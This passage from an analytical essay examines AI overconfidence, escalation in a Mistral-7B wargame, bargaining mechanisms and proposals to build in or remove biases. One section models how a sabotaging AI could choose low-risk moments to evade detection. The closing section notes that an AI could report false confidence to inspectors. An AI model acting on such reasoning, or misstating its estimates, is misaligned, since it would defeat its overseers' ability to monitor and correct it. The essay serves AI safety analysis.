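Elbaum and Panter adapted a wargame from an earlier study in which all five models escalated. Mistral-7B, a small open model, played eight countries over 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for moves such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times.

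| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to balance its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also reduced violent actions by more than 80%. The share of games with nuclear actions fell from about six in ten to none. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the average score by only 8%, though it warned that rivals may see weapons as threatening and misinterpret actions. Telling the model about misperception seems to have helped much less than telling it to look for a peaceful option.

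These scores measure actions, so they don't show that the model judged its rivals any better. A country could overrate its strength as much as before and still follow an instruction to be peaceful. The effect of temperature may also come partly from the scale. It runs much further up than down, so random choices tend to raise the average. All eight countries received the same instructions, so the game didn't test how a restrained country would fare against an unrestrained one. It also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals.

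Elbaum and Panter chose a model with little safety training to make the test harder. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but ten runs per version of one small model are weak evidence for that. The results do show that wording matters a great deal, so a user who wanted a more aggressive adviser could probably get one by changing the wording.

### Settling while the biases remain

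Rivals might settle even if neither becomes less overconfident. In the earlier dispute over $100, fighting costs each side $10 and each puts its chance of winning at 70%. Each therefore demands at least $60, so no fixed division will satisfy both.

A neutral forecaster could study both sides and announce that the odds are even. If each side moved halfway towards that forecast, both would put their chances at 60% and could accept an even split. If they moved only a third of the way, they would still fight. The formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to agents' records is a small working example of an outside forecast, and it could learn from a few hundred past tasks. But it needed the probabilities behind every word the agent wrote, and an AI might withhold those from anyone who could pass them to its rival.

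Forecasts that are only advice fail when each side trusts its own judgment more than the forecaster's. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing beforehand to divide the money according to the forecast. Each side would agree because it expects the forecast to confirm its own 70% estimate, and it would accept a trusted simulation of the war for the same reason.

Disclosure works differently, because it supplies missing information. Sometimes agents will disclose their strength without any special arrangement. If they can prove how strong they are, the strongest will do so to get better terms. Rivals will then assume that anyone who stays silent is average or weak, so the average agents will prove their strength too, and rivals will conclude that those still silent are weak.

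This fails when the proof would expose a weakness. Suppose B has a 70% chance of winning because of a secret weapon that A could defeat if it knew how it worked. B keeps quiet, so A thinks B is weak and offers $20, and B attacks. Clifton describes a solution in which B discloses the secret only if A first commits to a settlement and promises not to use what it learns. If A commits to paying $62 on proof of B's strength, B gets slightly more than the $60 it expects from war, and A keeps $38 instead of the $20 it would average by fighting. Clifton says his 2022 paper with DiGiovanni shows that agents able to disclose and commit in this way always have an equilibrium (a set of strategies that none of them gains by abandoning) without costly conflict.

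Agents may not find an equilibrium even when one exists, and the conditions for it are demanding. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Clifton also warns that AI systems might be able to start destructive wars before they can inspect one another this well, and that partly improving their ability to commit could make things worse by encouraging threats. Honest disclosure can even be manipulative. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The opponent truthfully commits to one reply, which changes the move that looks safest to the player and raises the opponent's payoff from 2 to 3.

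Conditional disclosure fails when the disagreement doesn't come from missing information. Even if B shows A everything about the weapon, an overconfident A may still believe that its own forces would win.

Tying the terms to a test can succeed here. Suppose the whole disagreement is about whether A's missile defence works. If it does, A would win 80% of the time, and if it doesn't, 20%. A is five-sixths sure that it works and B is five-sixths sure that it doesn't, which is why each puts its own chance at 70%. They agree to test it and give $80 to whoever is right and $20 to the other. Each side expects

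5/6 × $80 + 1/6 × $20 = $70

That is $10 more than either expects from a war. Neither has to learn anything or become less confident before signing, and their overconfidence makes the deal attractive to both.

If the test shows that the defence works, a reasonable B would expect only $10 from a war and would accept its $20. But a B that dismissed the test as rigged would still expect $60 from fighting and would want to break the agreement, so somebody has to be able to enforce it. Many disagreements, such as what a fair division would be, also don't depend on a fact that anyone can test.

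Another proposal accepts that some threats will lead to harm and tries to make that harm trivial. Clifton describes giving an AI a "surrogate goal", so that it would take a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its overseers value. If a rival misjudged the AI and carried out the harmless threat, people would lose very little. The rival would have to believe that this threat works just as well, or it would threaten people instead.

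### Artificial stupidity

Some writers propose making AI safer by giving it human weaknesses. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability. Video game designers already do this when they make an enemy's first shot miss. For a general AI, Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend limits on speed, memory and storage, and suggest that designers may also need to give it some human cognitive biases. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) quotes their claim that human biases "can limit the AGI's intelligence and make the AGI fundamentally safer". An AI no more capable than a person would have trouble defeating everyone who wanted to stop it.

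Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge several of the problems. A system on slow hardware could still reason better than people do, or it could buy more computing power online. Fully specifying the limits of human thought is also at least as hard as building a machine that can pass for a person in any conversation. Their storage limit of 10 gigabytes, which they chose partly to stop an AI from carrying all of Wikipedia, is now outdated, and a model small enough to meet it isn't necessarily restrained. Mistral-7B used nuclear weapons in Elbaum and Panter's original game. Its seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes in a common format, but compression would bring the model under the limit.

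The more basic objection is that bias changes what an AI tries to do, while weakness limits what it can do. A weak AI that judges its chances accurately has good reason to avoid a war with people, but one with human optimism may start a war and lose. Conflict would be more likely if an AI were given either of two human biases from Trazzi and Yampolskiy's survey: unrealistic hopes of good outcomes, and the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances.

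If designers wanted to add a bias for the sake of peace, underconfidence would be a better candidate. Tan and colleagues show how to do this with a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. The expected reward is still highest when the model states its true chance of being right, but overstating that chance lowers the reward more than understating it by the same amount. For an agent that is right 70% of the time, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by about 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by about 0.05. A model that learns imperfectly will therefore tend to understate its confidence. In their experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more tended to produce less overconfident models.

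Two rivals that each lowered their estimates from 70% to 60% could settle. But an AI that underrates itself may also overrate its enemies, and that fear can lead it to start a war. Suppose again that peace is worth half as much as victory, so that a frightened agent attacks when its chance of winning is more than half the chance that no rival takes over. An accurate agent with a 20% chance of winning and a 50% risk of takeover will wait, because 20% is less than half of the 50% chance that no rival takes over. An agent that underrates itself might put its chance of winning at 15% and the risk of takeover at 80%. It will attack, because 15% is more than half of the remaining 20%.

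### Biases that might improve judgment

Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, argue that some human biases would make machines more accurate. They say mental shortcuts can give better predictions when the future differs from the past or data is scarce. A complex model may fit chance details of old cases so closely that it predicts new ones badly. The usual defence of shortcuts, that they save effort, matters less for a computer.

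The statistical argument divides a forecaster's average squared error, apart from unavoidable noise, into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose one method predicts the length of a war with no average error, but its predictions scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 7 months. Its mean squared error is 49. A crude rule whose predictions are 4 months too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 3 months, has a mean squared error of 16 + 9 = 25, so its forecasts are better despite the bias.

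However, "bias" here means a shift in an estimate, which isn't necessarily an error by the standards of probability theory. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse also shifts each estimate towards a prior, which is what probability theory recommends if the prior is right. The argument supports simple rules and good priors, but it supports a bias such as overconfidence only if that bias reduces the total error.

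Fabi and Hagendorff describe their proposals as tentative and don't test them. They expect no benefit when a task is well defined, computing power is ample and conditions change little, and they note that no built-in assumption works best for every problem. They also accept that human shortcuts suit the conditions in which people evolved and learned. A war between AI systems would be very different from those conditions.

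They also propose selecting training data that over-represents ethically desirable behaviour. This could make an AI more willing to compromise, but it might also teach the AI that everyone else is willing, as may have happened to GPT-5.2 before Payne's nuclear games. Developers who want a peaceful AI would need to teach it to prefer peace without teaching it to expect peace from others.

The political scientist Dominic Johnson, who helped develop the model in which overconfidence is beneficial, defends human biases in politics in his book *Strategic Instincts* (2020). He argues that overconfidence, suspicion of rivals' motives and loyalty to one's own group can still give leaders an advantage, although they cause disasters in other circumstances. George Washington's confidence, for example, helped keep the American Revolution going against a much stronger Britain. In the 1930s, British leaders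 might have confronted Hitler earlier if they had been quicker to assume the worst about him.

Hindsight makes these examples look stronger than they are. People remember Washington's confidence as an asset because he won. A leader equally quick to assume the worst could have started a needless war over a faulty radar. Some of the advantages also depend on human psychology. Soldiers may need hope to keep fighting through a bad winter, but a designer can make an AI keep pursuing a long shot as long as the possible gain justifies it, without giving it a false belief about the odds. A bias that helps one leader may also leave both countries worse off.

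### Accurate judgment in a hostile AI

Better judgment makes an AI more effective at whatever it is trying to do. Damani and colleagues had a model answer each question many times and chose the final answer by vote. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence gave more correct results than counting all votes equally.

An AI that wanted to sabotage its developers could use the same skill to choose when to act. Suppose it has a 90% chance of escaping notice on half of its opportunities and a 30% chance on the rest. If it is overconfident and takes whatever opportunity comes up, its chance of escaping notice averages 60% per attempt, and its chance of escaping notice in all ten of ten attempts is 0.6%. If it can recognise the safer opportunities and takes only those, its chance over ten attempts is 35%.

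This is a good reason to worry about an AI's goals before improving its judgment, but it does little to justify leaving the AI overconfident on purpose. An overconfident AI will attempt more attacks, and even a failed attack can do great damage. Its developers would also be relying on a flaw that the next round of training could remove. A partial solution is to keep the calibrated estimates in a separate system, like Zhang and colleagues' formula, and show them only to the agent's overseers. The agent might eventually learn to make the same estimates, but its overseers would at least have them first.

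### Giving up overconfidence alone

A side that corrects its own overconfidence may get a worse settlement if its rival stays overconfident. Suppose A and B each believe they have a 60% chance of winning the $100 dispute, so an even split is the only settlement both will accept. If only A corrects its estimate to 50%, it will accept as little as $40, while B still insists on $50. If they settle at the midpoint of that range, A gets $45, which is $5 less than it would have received from the even split.

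If both instead began at 70%, they would have fought, and at even odds each would have ended up with $40 on average. If A alone corrects its estimate to 50%, they can settle with $40 for A and $60 for B. Compared with the war, A loses nothing and B gains $20. Anyone who wants peace should welcome this, but a developer who sees B as a dangerous competitor might not, especially if B can use the extra money to become stronger before the next dispute.

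A could try to protect itself by holding accurate beliefs but refusing bad offers. Clifton mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different ideas of fairness. The agent refuses an unfair demand just often enough that making it doesn't pay. Suppose $50 is fair, B demands $60, and a war would really be worth $40 to B. If A accepts with probability x, B gets

60x + 40(1 − x) = 40 + 20x

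on average, which is less than $50 whenever x is below one half. This deters a greedy rival that knows the odds. It doesn't deter a sincerely overconfident one, which thinks that a war would also bring it $60 and so sees no cost in making the demand.

The two sides could instead agree to correct their systems at the same time, as countries sometimes agree to disarm together. Each would want to check the other's work. Inspectors would have to compare each AI's stated estimates with the offers it accepts and the risks it takes, because an AI could report 50% confidence while planning on 70%.
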